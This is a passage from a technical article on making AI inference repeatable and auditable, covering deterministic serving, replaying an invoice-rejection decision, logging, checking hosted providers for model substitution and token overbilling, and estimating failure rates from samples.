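Both groups propose faster methods. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast standard kernels and make every batch the same size. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt separately and then generates text in batches of 256, filling any empty places with dummy requests. Most standard kernels treat every place in a batch alike, so a request's output doesn't depend on its place or on the other requests. CoRun produced between 15% and 324% more text per second than batch-invariant kernels. It suits large jobs that keep the batch full. With only one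 real request, it was slower than the batch-invariant kernels once the batch size exceeded 64.

LLM-42, a system by Gond and colleagues, lets the server generate text as usual and checks it afterwards. It recomputes recent tokens in blocks of fixed size, and if a token differs, it discards everything from that point and continues from the last match. More than half of the requests never needed a correction. Only requests that ask for determinism need this extra computation, which is an advantage when few do. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, who were comparing LLM-42 with their own system, it was slower than batch-invariant kernels when every request asked for determinism.

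A deterministic mode may not produce identical results every time. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang by comparing the models' raw scores bit by bit. They varied the batch size, the way the server split long prompts, and whether it reused stored work from earlier requests. Three of the four deterministic configurations matched every time with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test with Google's smaller Gemma 3 4B. This comparison is stricter than most auditors need, since a small difference in scores changes the text only when the top scores are nearly tied.

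Qin and colleagues then built a server with a machine-checked proof that a request's scores depend only on its own tokens and the fixed configuration. Its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons. The proof still relies on some unverified parts, including the compiler that translates the kernels for the GPU. It also doesn't show that the scores are correct. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a server could satisfy their definition of determinism while computing something other than the intended model.

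Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, found that a deterministic mode can fail under load. They ran an open model on their own server, using vLLM's batch-invariant mode, and repeatedly asked it to rank ten solutions to an arithmetic problem. Among well-formed replies, the rankings matched exactly 98.7% of the time when the server was quiet, but only 89% of the time when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. Testing only when the server was quiet would therefore have missed most of the variation. The study covered one model on one type of GPU, and its software was older than the version Qin and colleagues tested.

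Even a deterministic server gives the same output only if its configuration stays the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of GPUs can significantly change a model's responses. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, were especially sensitive because a rounding difference in an early token could change the rest of the reasoning.

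### Are small models more repeatable?

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, reached a different conclusion about the cause. They gave five models three financial tasks: answering questions from company filings, summarising information in a fixed format, and writing database queries. They ran each model 16 times on each task and counted outputs as identical only if every character matched. The table shows the results at temperature zero.

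| Model | Where it ran | Filings | Summaries | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Local machine | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | IBM cloud | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | IBM cloud | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | IBM cloud | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | IBM cloud | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Khatchadourian and Franco, who work at IBM, call nondeterminism in the largest models "an emergent property of model architecture". They recommend models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work and classify the 120-billion-parameter model as non-compliant.

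The study doesn't establish that size is the cause, because it didn't run all the models in the same way. One of the two models that repeated their outputs perfectly ran on a local machine, while the other four ran in IBM's cloud. Granite repeated perfectly in the cloud too, so the difference between local and cloud can't be the whole explanation. But a cloud provider may spread a large model over several GPUs, store its numbers at a different precision, or batch its requests with more from other customers, and any of these could affect the result.

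GPT-OSS-120B differs from the small models in design as well as size. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, so many more tokens could flip. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 had to discard 18% of tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters, 24% for one with 32 billion, and 45% for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. They suggest that a small rounding difference can make the router pick different sub-networks, so the two runs then do different calculations. In these figures, the model's design has a much larger effect than its size.

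The Feynman test is stronger evidence against size as the cause of varying outputs. Qwen3-235B has almost twice as many parameters as GPT-OSS-120B, and it gave 1,000 identical answers once Thinking Machines Lab changed the kernels. The model itself didn't change, so its size can't make it inherently unrepeatable. Khatchadourian and Franco accept that special kernels might help in theory, but they didn't try any.

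Sixteen runs also leave a lot of uncertainty. By the paper's calculation, a model whose outputs matched in all 16 runs could have a true match rate as low as 81%. GPT-OSS-120B's outputs matched in 2 of 16 database queries at temperature zero and in 5 of 16 at 0.2. The increase may well be chance, but the results suggest that temperature had little to do with this model's variation.

The results are still useful to someone choosing between these particular services, since GPT-OSS-120B varied far more than Granite. But they don't justify a rule that regulated companies should avoid large models. A company that switched to a small model for repeatability might get more wrong answers, with the same errors on every run.

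### Hosted services in 2026

Most companies rent a language model from a provider and can't change its kernels. In August 2026, Zhu and Zhang sent 100 ranking requests to each of four hosted services, five times a day on two days. Among rankings from the same day, the median share that matched exactly was 88% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 85% for GPT-4.1, 78% for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 74% for Mistral Small.

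Requiring identical rankings is a demanding test, because swapping any two of the ten solutions counts as a failure. A service's measured repeatability depends on how much of its output has to match. In an earlier trial on a Qwen service, 78 of 100 rankings matched exactly, but 95 had the same solution in first place.

Results a day apart agreed as often as results from the same day, so overnight updates can't explain the variation. Some services return a "fingerprint", a code that is supposed to identify the system that handled the request, but these codes didn't explain the variation either. OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 different values in one day, and answers with the same fingerprint agreed no more often than answers with different ones. With DeepSeek, 12% of the rankings changed even though the fingerprint stayed the same.

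Sometimes the variation affects only the wording. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) counted the different programs that models wrote in 50 runs of the same request. Mistral Medium wrote between 42 and 50 versions, depending on the prompt, and three Claude 4.5 models wrote between 3 and 21. The versions differed in things like variable names, spacing and comments. Claude Haiku 4.5 had given identical output in every run of the paper's other prompts, so a model that repeats itself on one prompt may not do so on the next.

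In other cases the answer itself changes. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models each graduate economics problem five times at temperature zero. On average, the final answer changed about 0.65 times over the five runs. In pilot runs, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, changed its answer on about one problem in five.

Akimitsu reached the models through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards each request to one of several companies hosting the same model. One host cut off R1's answers at about 4,000 tokens and another at about 16,000. Two identical requests could therefore run under different limits, and the shorter limit could stop the model before it finished reasoning.

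Settings don't always work as expected. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, set to a temperature of 0.7, took the same sequence of actions in more than 99% of runs. Its outputs began to vary properly only after the experimenters also set top-p, which restricts the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given total. The first result alone would have made the model seem far more repeatable than it was. Zhu and Zhang could not use a temperature of zero with one provider, which accepted only 0.6.

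### What to pin and what to test

The invoice company can make its first two components repeatable fairly easily. A new software version that adds up the classifier's trees in another order could change the last digits of a score, which would matter only if the score were almost exactly on a threshold. The company can keep the same software version and round scores to, say, six decimal places before comparing them. The text recogniser may be a neural network with the same batch effects as a language model, and these could change an amount when "1" and "7" are nearly tied. If the company runs the recogniser itself, it can process one page at a time, which adds little processing time for a small network. Randomness from training will return only when the company retrains these components.

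For the language model, the company should record and hold fixed:

- the weights and their numerical precision or, for a hosted model, the dated version name and the company that hosts it;
- the type and number of GPUs, and the versions of the serving software and kernels;
- the exact text of the request, including the order of any attached documents;
- the temperature, top-p and maximum length of the answer;
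- the seed and the generator's position, if the temperature is above zero.

The order of retrieved documents is easy to overlook. If a search tool returns three earlier invoices from the same supplier and two are equally relevant, the order of those two may vary between runs, which changes the model's input. Khatchadourian and Franco prevented this with fixed rules for breaking ties.

The company then has to test whether these measures work on its own invoices. It should run the same requests alone, in batches of different sizes, at the busiest time of day and after restarting the server. It should also decide in advance which parts of the output have to match. If only the decision and the amount matter, a letter that begins "We regret" in one run and "Unfortunately" in another still passes.

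Rare variation takes many runs to find. If a model gives a different decision in 1% of runs, 16 runs have only a 15% chance of including one, while 300 runs have a 95% chance. Spreading the runs over many invoices is better than repeating one, because for most invoices the possible decisions will not be nearly tied.

If a hosted model doesn't give the same output every time, the company can combine several runs. For the model that drafts "reject" nine times in ten and "query" one time in ten, two single runs agree 82% of the time, while two majority votes, each over five independent runs, agree 98% of the time. In a simulation based on their own measurements, Zhu and Zhang found that combining five rankings raised exact agreement from 80% to 98%. The company has to fix the number of runs beforehand and keep them all, or someone could rerun the model until it gave the answer they wanted.

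### When determinism is worth the cost

The delay from deterministic serving may be trivial for a small user. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, it added 16 seconds per 1,000 short answers. A company that drafts 2,000 letters a month on its own GPU would hardly notice, even if its letters were several times as long as those answers. However, a large provider that lost 74% of its throughput would need almost four times as many GPUs to serve the same customers, which helps explain why hosted services rarely offer determinism.

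Determinism is most valuable when engineers need to compare two runs, for example to trace a wrong decision back to a misread amount. With a deterministic model, if they change one line of the prompt and 3% of the decisions change, they can attribute all of those changes to the new line.

For these uses, the company could switch on the deterministic mode only for its tests and for disputed invoices, and leave it off for routine letters that a clerk reads before sending. Outputs might differ slightly between the two modes, so the company should also test with the mode off. Tests at temperature zero can miss failures that appear only at a higher temperature.

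## Replaying a past decision

Six months after the company rejected the €1,840 invoice, the supplier complains, and an auditor has to find out what happened. The auditor can replay the case by running it again under a stated configuration and comparing the result with the record. Determinism helps more with replay than with any other part of the audit, but only if the company kept everything that went into the decision.

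This example replaces the boosted trees with the short logistic formula given earlier, to keep the arithmetic easy. According to the record, the recogniser read the amount as €7,840, the supplier was new, the formula gave a fraud score of 0.92, and the language model drafted a rejection.

The auditor first reruns the formula on the recorded inputs. If it returns 0.92 again, the record is at least consistent with the formula the company claims to have used. Next, the auditor looks for the faulty stage. The scan clearly shows €1,840, so the recogniser introduced the error. Rerunning the recogniser may well produce €7,840 again, in which case it passes the replay despite having misread the amount. Last, the auditor changes one field at a time. With the correct amount, the score falls to 0.36. If the company had also dealt with the supplier before, the score would have been 0.11.

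European law gives a reason to replay a decision about a person with one field changed. In the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone operator had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit score. The credit agency told her little except that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The Court held that it could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, and that handing over an algorithm was not a sufficient explanation.

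An expert appointed by the Vienna court in that case also wanted the agency to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after the woman's. The list would let her check whether the agency had treated other people the same way, which a replay of her own case can't show.

One-field tests are harder to interpret when a model draws its words at random. Suppose that with the wrong amount the model gives "query" a probability of 49% and "reject" 44%, and the recorded seed produces the number 0.62, which picks "reject". With the right amount the probabilities become 65% and 25%, so 0.62 now picks "query". The misreading changed the outcome for this supplier, but if the number had been 0.70, the model would have drafted "reject" both times. The auditor should also report that the chance of rejection fell from 44% to 25%, because that doesn't depend on a single random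 draw.

### What the record must contain

Nobody can replay a deterministic component's past decision if one of the original inputs is missing. The formula gets its "new supplier" field from the company's payment database. By September the company has paid two other invoices from this supplier, so the database returns "no" and the formula gives 0.72 every time the auditor runs it. Unless the company saved the field's value in March, the auditor may never learn why the record shows 0.92.

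The auditor can replay the language model, despite its random draws, if the company kept the prompt, the seed and the full configuration.

| Stage | What to keep | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | The original image file | The recogniser may read a compressed copy differently |
| Text recogniser | Weights, software version, settings, and the text it returned | Shows whether the misreading began here |
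| Classifier | Model version, every input value as it stood, and the score | Databases change after the decision |
| Language model | Exact prompt, model version, settings, seed, every tool response, and the complete reply | Any of these can change the draft |

An exact replay doesn't always require the slower deterministic kernels. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran open models on rented GPUs with unmodified serving software. The results matched to the last bit, even between two different cards of the same type, when the runs used the same type of GPU, software versions, number format for the weights, way of splitting the model across GPUs, and batch size.

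Of these conditions, only the batch size changes while the server is running, because requests come and go. The server therefore has to log it at every step, or about 300 whole numbers for a 300-token letter. In Cankaya's tests, the content of the other requests didn't affect the result, so a provider wouldn't have to store other customers' data to make a replay possible. The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers. Their GPU code added partial results in whatever order they arrived, so logging the batch size doesn't help.

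A log can satisfy the law without containing this much. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the European Commission's *Article 12* page lists purposes such as identifying situations in which the system may present a risk. A log could serve that purpose without the seed or the batch size. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the international standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft in June 2026 but was not yet finished.

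Logs can also be wrong. Khatchadourian, who built a framework for replaying financial agents (language models that call software tools), describes several faults in the project's own records. The logs for the Claude models listed the temperature as zero, but the program never sent a temperature, so the models ran at the provider's default. When the program couldn't find a decision in a reply, it filled in a default label without marking it. It also rewrote the logs of cases where the decision had varied, which an investigator would most want to examine, and left their lists of tool outputs empty. A company can avoid these faults by logging the request it actually sent and keeping the raw reply with the decision extracted from it.

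The auditor also has to decide how to handle tool responses. In a live rerun, the model calls its tools again, so the auditor learns what the system would do with today's data. In a controlled replay, the auditor gives the model the responses saved in March. But the model may make a tool call it didn't make in March, which will have no saved response. The simplest rule is to stop the replay there and record the new call as the first difference between the runs.

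### What counts as the same result

Khatchadourian's framework compares runs at five levels. The table applies them to an invoice system whose language model can check bank accounts and search old invoices.

| What the auditor compares | A difference this could reveal |
|---|---|
| Decision | One run drafts "reject" and another "query" |
| Which tools the model called | Only one run checks the bank account |
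| Order and repetition of the calls | One run searches the old invoices twice |
| Calls and their inputs | One run searches under the supplier's former name |
| Calls, inputs and responses | The same search finds two invoices in one run and three in another |

Two runs with the same calls, inputs and responses must have called the same tools. Whether they reached the same decision is a separate question, since two runs can make the same calls and decide differently, or reach the same decision after different calls.

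Khatchadourian compared an agent's decisions, the tools it called and the order in which it called them across 2,957 recorded runs on two synthetic tasks of 50 cases each. In one task the agent assessed alerts about suspicious transactions, and in the other it chose what to do about errors in financial data. On the data-error task, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in every run for 84% of cases, but it called the same tools in every run for only 56% and called them in the same order for 26%.

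On the transaction alerts, GPT-OSS 20B repeated its sequence of tools in 46 of the 50 cases but its decision in only 43. In three cases, it used the same sequence but reached a different decision.

One of the data errors was a negative trade price. Claude Sonnet 4's recorded decision was "quarantine" in all three runs, but it called the tool for alerting a person in only the first run. If the firm's procedures required that alert, an auditor who compared only the decisions would have missed two failures. "Quarantine" was also the default label that the program filled in when it couldn't read a reply, so the three matching decisions may not have come from the model.

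Newer models show the same pattern. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 cases. On average, 94% to 95% of runs gave the most common decision for their case, but only 45% to 52% followed the most common path, with inputs and responses counted as part of the path. The lowest possible figure with three runs is 33%, so the paths repeated very little.

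Some of that variation is harmless, because the comparison counts any change of wording in a free-text field as a new path. But in one case, three runs of Claude Sonnet 5 searched a history of past fixes with slightly different terms. One run found nothing, and the other two found an entry covering 50 earlier cases. All three reached the same decision.

The number of runs also affects how repeatable a component looks. If it gives its usual answer with probability $p$ and one other answer the rest of the time, the probability that $k$ independent runs all agree is

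$$p^k + (1-p)^k.$$

For the component described earlier, with $p = 0.9$, this falls from 73% with three runs to about 43% with eight.

Khatchadourian's first study ran hosted models three times per case and local ones eight times, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS 20B both repeated their decisions in 84% of the data-error cases, but Claude did so over three runs and GPT-OSS over eight. If there were two possible answers and every case was equally likely to vary, Claude's score implies a probability $p$ of about 0.94 for the more likely answer, and eight runs would have agreed in only 63% of cases. If instead most cases never varied and the rest were equally likely to get either answer, eight runs would have agreed in 79%. GPT-OSS was therefore probably more repeatable than Claude.

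### Repeated answers without evidence

A model can repeat an answer that breaks the rule it was supposed to apply. In a small test in DFAH-Bench, IBM's Granite 4.1 3B had to escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more between two accounts. For a difference of 2,000 cents, it answered "investigate" all three times.

A larger test in DFAH-Bench compared two automatic checks on a banking assistant and found that the more repeatable one was less accurate. Each check had to allow an action, block it, or send it for review if necessary evidence was missing. Khatchadourian wrote 108 situations with a correct answer for each and ran both checks on each one three times. A general language model gave its most common verdict 93.1% of the time and was right 82.6% of the time. A specialised service that picks from fixed categories gave its most common verdict 98.7% of the time but was right 54.5% of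 the time.

The specialised service often approved actions without the evidence it needed. In one test, a customer wanted to use a referral offer that expired on a known date, but the input did not include today's date. The service approved all 40 such requests, and more runs could not have supplied the missing date.

Suppose the letter to the supplier gives as its reason that the bank account on the invoice doesn't match the company's records. To check this, the auditor needs to see what the account lookup returned in March. If the lookup found no account, the model had no basis for the statement, even if it writes the same sentence in every replay. Khatchadourian suggests measuring the share of an answer's checkable claims that the saved evidence supports. A letter with three of its four such claims supported would score 75%. Someone still has to decide what counts as support, and the framework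 doesn't include a tested method for doing so automatically.

Agreement between runs can also hide gaps in the records. Khatchadourian took the records of 48 runs and deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from each. The damaged records still matched each other perfectly because they all lacked the same thing. A check for required tools found only half of them, since the other half came from cases where the tools were optional. Comparing each record with a second log, written as each tool finished, found all the damaged records. Keeping a second log adds little overhead, but both logs would miss anything that happened outside the software that writes them.

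### Checking a provider from outside

A company that rents its language model can't rerun a request from March on the provider's servers as they were in March. It may also suspect that the provider quietly used a cheaper model than the one it advertised. An outsider can test for that substitution without getting identical outputs.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks a past output by replaying the random draws. Most serving software draws a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total, which gives the same probabilities as the method described earlier. Suppose the scores are 2.0 for "query", 1.9 for "reject" and 0 for "pay", and the seed produces the random numbers 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. The totals are 2.1, 2.4 and 1.0, so the model should write "reject". If the provider's letter has "query" there instead, that token's total is 0.3 below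 the highest, far more than rounding usually explains.

The auditor runs the whole letter through a trusted copy of the model and averages this shortfall over all the tokens. Normally, more than 98% of tokens match and have a shortfall of zero. The auditor sets the highest acceptable average by running the same test on servers known to run the model correctly, preferably with several types of GPU.

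Karvonen and colleagues measured how well the test separates honest from faulty servers using the AUC, roughly the probability that a faulty server scores worse than an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 300 tokens, the length of one letter, the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, were:

| Fault | AUC with 300 tokens |
|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 |
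| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.999 |
| Stored intermediate results compressed to 8 bits | 0.92 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.56 |

One letter from March would therefore usually be enough to detect a heavily compressed model, but not a slightly raised temperature. The method needs the model's weights, so it doesn't work for closed models. It also needs the seed unless the temperature is zero, and a dishonest provider could serve the proper model only for those temperature-zero requests.

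A high score doesn't prove cheating. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services running Llama 3.1 8B. Two behaved much as advertised, and three differed more from the reference. Two of those three used an older prompt template, which probably explained much of the difference.

Other tests need only the text of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes one that sends 200 requests and uses a local copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each answer is. It first adjusts for temperature, since honest providers choose different settings, and then counts the answers that are still too surprising. On 26 real services presumed honest, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a simulated provider replaced 10% of answers with those of another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It never detected the substitution in one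 set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, even with 400 requests.

A customer of a closed model has no local copy of it. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods, notes that such a customer can only compare the service with samples it collected earlier. The invoice company should therefore save a few hundred answers when it first approves the model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) reports that, with stored samples, 250 requests were enough to distinguish 16 models, including models from the same family, but only when the substitute answered every request.

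The survey adds that these output-only tests can't verify a bill. Providers charge by the token, and the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. "Morocco" may be one token, but a provider could report it as "Mor", "oc" and "co" and charge for three. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a test for this that works even though the model's answers vary. It has four steps:

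1. Send a request and note how many tokens the provider reports for the answer.
2. Use the model's next-token probabilities to estimate how many tokens it would use on average for that exact text, and subtract this from the reported number to get the excess, $E$.
3. Start with a running total $M$ of 1, and after each answer multiply it by $1 + \lambda E$, where $\lambda$ is a small fixed number.
4. Accuse the provider if $M$ ever exceeds $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable probability of a false accusation.

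With an honest provider, $E$ is zero on average, so $M$ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with €1, makes only fair bets and never goes into debt. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching €20. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, the threshold is 20, so the probability of falsely accusing an honest provider is at most 5%. The auditor can check the total after every answer and stop at any time without raising that limit.

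The test quickly catches a provider that adds two tokens to every answer. With $\lambda$ at 0.07, the value used for a small Llama model, $M$ grows by 14% per answer and passes 20 after 23 answers. In practice, $E$ varies from one answer to the next, which slows the test down. Artola Velasco and colleagues detected simulated cheating within about 70 answers and never accused an honest provider in 150 audits of each of three models. Auditors can also run the test on old bills, so they can still catch a provider that has stopped cheating. But they need the model's next-token probabilities, and for a closed model the provider has to give them access.

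*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to audit a closed model without seeing its weights. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, so it cannot switch models later without detection. The auditor sends ordinary-looking requests and afterwards asks for proof of how closely the scores behind each answer match those of the committed model at full precision. Rounding causes small differences, which are acceptable, but substituting another model causes much larger ones.

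The number of requests to check depends on how often the provider cheats and how often a check exposes a bad answer. Suppose it cheats on 10% of requests and a check exposes only 1% of bad answers, with no false alarms. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the auditor needs

$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.1 \times 0.01)} \approx 3{,}000$$

requests. If a check exposed half of the bad answers, 59 would be enough. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses nearly the same formula for a test based only on the returned text. Guo and colleagues put the cost to the provider at under 1% of its throughput, because it has to prove only the few answers that the auditor picks. Their calculation assumes that the provider can't tell the auditor's requests from anyone else's.

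## Estimating how often the component will fail on new inputs

When an auditor replays an old invoice, the result applies only to that invoice. The company also needs to know how many of next month's invoices its components will get wrong. Those invoices haven't arrived yet, so the auditor has to estimate the failure rate from a sample.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a component gives an unacceptable output when it runs on input $x$. If the component is deterministic, $p(x)$ is either 0 or 1. If it draws its words at random, $p(x)$ can be anything in between. The failure rate is the average of $p(x)$ over the inputs the component meets in use:

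$$\theta = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x),$$

where $D(x)$ is the share of inputs that are $x$. Replays give individual values of $p(x)$, but the auditor needs the average.

### One run on each of 300 invoices

Suppose the auditor picks 300 of last quarter's invoices independently at random and runs the component once per pick. Each run has probability θ of failing, whether the component always fails on a few invoices or occasionally fails on all of them. The number of failures therefore follows a binomial distribution with 300 trials and probability θ. This is true for both deterministic and random components, so the auditor gets equally good evidence about either.

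A component with failure rate θ processes all 300 invoices without a failure with probability $(1-\theta)^{300}$, which is 5% when θ is 0.99%. After a test with no failures, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 29 as the number of failure-free trials needed to show a failure rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

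Even a good component often makes errors in a test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of processing 300 invoices without an error. If the component fails on six of the 300, the estimated failure rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

These calculations rest on assumptions that have nothing to do with determinism. The auditor has to draw the invoices from real use and know the right answer for each. The draws must also be independent. If all 300 invoices come from ten suppliers with ten layouts, the sample may provide little more information than ten invoices would.

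As with the test data in the PIC/S draft, developers must not have used the test invoices to improve the component, including by adjusting the language model's prompt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, calls breaking this rule "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in tuning a model for a test.

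An auditor who runs a deterministic component 300 times on one invoice learns no more than from running it once. A subtler mistake is to run 60 invoices five times each and report 300 clean results. The auditor has tested only 60 invoices, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 4.9%, not 1%.

### Two components that fail 2% of the time

Component A always fails on a fixed 2% of invoices and never on the rest, while component B has a 2% chance of failing each time it processes any invoice. They have the same failure rate, but an auditor would find their failures in different ways.

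| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing a failure in one run on each of 150 random invoices | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of seeing a failure in 150 runs of one random invoice | 2% | 95% |
| Failure rate if the company takes the majority of three runs | 2% | 0.12% |

The errors also affect different people. Suppose 100 suppliers each send the company ten invoices a month, and component A fails on the layouts that two of them use. Over a year, each component makes about 240 errors. Component A gets all 120 invoices from each of those two suppliers wrong and makes no errors on invoices from the other 98. Component B averages 2.4 errors per supplier, and about 91 of the 100 suppliers are affected by at least one.

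If component B gets a supplier's invoice wrong, the supplier can ask for another run, which will probably be right. Another run doesn't help the two suppliers whose invoices component A gets wrong. But if the company notices that component A's errors come from two layouts, it can send those invoices to a clerk and avoid every failure. It can't do this with component B, because nothing about an invoice shows whether the next run will fail.

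Most language models fall between the two. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83% accuracy. In one, the models answered questions about simple tables, and in the other, they judged whether logical arguments were valid. On the tables, the models were more consistent from run to run but their accuracy varied more from question to question, which is closer to component A. On the arguments, they more often gave both right and wrong answers to the same question.

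### Dividing a budget between invoices and runs

If the auditor tests $n$ random invoices with $m$ runs each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{m}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of $p(x)$ between invoices, and $\mu_w$ is the average of $p(x)(1-p(x))$, which measures the variation between runs on the same invoice. The two always add up to $\theta(1-\theta)$. Extra runs reduce only the second term, while extra invoices reduce both.

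For components A and B, $\theta(1-\theta)$ is 0.0196, all of it in the first term for A and in the second for B. With 300 invoices run once each, the standard error is 0.81 percentage points for both. With 60 invoices run five times each, it is still 0.81 for B but rises to 1.81 for A. So if the auditor pays only for runs, running each invoice once is never worse than running fewer invoices several times.

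Repetition can be worthwhile if new test invoices are expensive. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the best number of runs per input as

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_w}{\sigma_b^2}\times\frac{c_x}{c_r}},$$

where $c_x$ is the cost of adding an input and $c_r$ the cost of a run. Suppose a clerk has to work out the right decision for each invoice at a cost of €3, a run costs 3 cents, and $\mu_w$ is a quarter of $\sigma_b^2$. The best number of runs is then five. With €600, the auditor can test 190 invoices five times each or 198 invoices once, and the first plan gives a confidence interval about 6% narrower. But if the clerk also has to read every draft letter, at €1 each, the formula gives 0.85, so the auditor should run each invoice once.

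Zhou, Wen and colleagues also measured how much repetition could help in practice. They tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, using two versions of the instructions and running each five times, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, which left little variation for extra runs to average out. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The gain would probably be larger at a higher temperature.

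Treating the five runs of each problem as independent tests produced confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were too close to separate. The study recommends starting with two or three runs per problem, mainly to measure $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_b^2$, and then using the rest of the budget for new problems.

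NIST's February report distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). With a deterministic model, one run per question gives the benchmark accuracy exactly, but the generalized accuracy is still uncertain. For example, a deterministic text recogniser that reads 59 of 60 test invoices correctly gets the same score on every rerun, but the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate on new invoices runs from almost zero to about 9%.

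The people or models that grade the outputs add their own errors. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge whether 141 fixed answers were safe, varying the judges' instructions and temperature. Disagreement between judges about particular answers accounted for 44% of the variance, while the wording of the instructions and the temperature each accounted for less than 5%. Doubling the number of answers would have cut the variance by 39%, but using only one judge would have roughly doubled it.

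### Failures too rare to count

The auditor needs about 300,000 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one invoice in 100,000 leads to a payment to the wrong account. At 1,000 invoices a month, the company would take 25 years to receive that many.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean safety test, one that finds no harmful responses, should change an auditor's mind. With 520 harmful prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the model responds harmfully to 0.5% of such prompts as it is if the rate is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, so the auditor learns almost nothing about which of those two rates is correct.

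Kaur, who works at a security company, concludes that for very rare harms, auditors should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The calculation assumes roughly independent trials and a constant failure rate, and it gives the same result for deterministic and random models.

An auditor may also worry about kinds of failure that haven't appeared yet. A classic method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. Suppose the auditor checks 3,000 invoices and finds many misread amounts, several swapped dates, and six other kinds of error that each occurred once. The chance that the next invoice produces a new kind of error is then about 6 in 3,000, or 0.2%.

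*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit for this probability that stays valid even if the auditor checks it after every test. Its simulations draw 3,000 sessions at a time from a collection of 4,961 sorted by type of failure, so the true probability is known. The auditor has to decide what counts as a separate type of failure, and a finer classification will leave more types undiscovered.

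### Temperature zero in use and in testing

A good argument for running a language model at temperature zero is that it can eliminate occasional failures on a given prompt. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model drafts an unacceptable letter for a certain prompt once in 1,000 runs. If the letter it drafts at temperature zero is acceptable and the server is deterministic, the failure probability for that exact prompt falls to zero. Over 100,000 runs of that prompt, the company avoids about 100 bad letters.

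Greedy decoding can also make failures more frequent, because it turns a likely error into a certain one. Suppose the model chooses between a right and a wrong one-word decision, and sampling picks the wrong one 2% of the time on easy invoices and 60% of the time on hard ones. Greedy decoding is always right on the easy invoices and always wrong on the hard ones. If 1% of invoices are hard, greedy decoding lowers the failure rate from 2.6% to 1%. If 10% are hard, it raises the rate from 7.8% to 10%.

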